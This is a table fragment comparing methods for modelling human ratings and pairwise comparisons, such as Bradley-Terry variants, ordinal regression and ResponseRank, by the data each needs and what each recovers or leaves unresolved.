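| Regression on ratings | Ratings | Prompt level, preference strength, ties | Rater offsets remain |
| Regression with a term per rater | Rater identities, with overlap or random assignment | Prompt level, preference strength, ties | Floors, ceilings and changing severity remain |
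| Regression on rating gaps | Two ratings from the same rater | Preference strength, ties | Prompt level |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Comparisons | Order | Prompt level, ties and most preference strength |
| Margin or scaled Bradley-Terry | Comparisons with strengths | Order, some preference strength | Prompt level, ties |
| Ordinal labels for pairs | Comparisons with graded labels | Preference strength, ties | Prompt level; differences in how raters use the labels remain |
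| *ResponseRank* | A signal of strength within each group | Order of preferences and of their strengths | Prompt level |
| Ordinal regression on single responses | Graded feedback | Prompt level, order of the grades | Rater differences remain |
| Cross-prompt comparisons | Raters with a steady standard, with overlap or random assignment | Relative prompt levels | Zero point of the whole scale |
| Comparisons with anchors | Some ratings, often one per prompt | Order, approximate prompt level | Offsets in the anchor ratings remain |
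| Combined regression and Bradley-Terry | Ratings and comparisons | Prompt level, preference strength, finer order | Rater offsets remain unless corrected |
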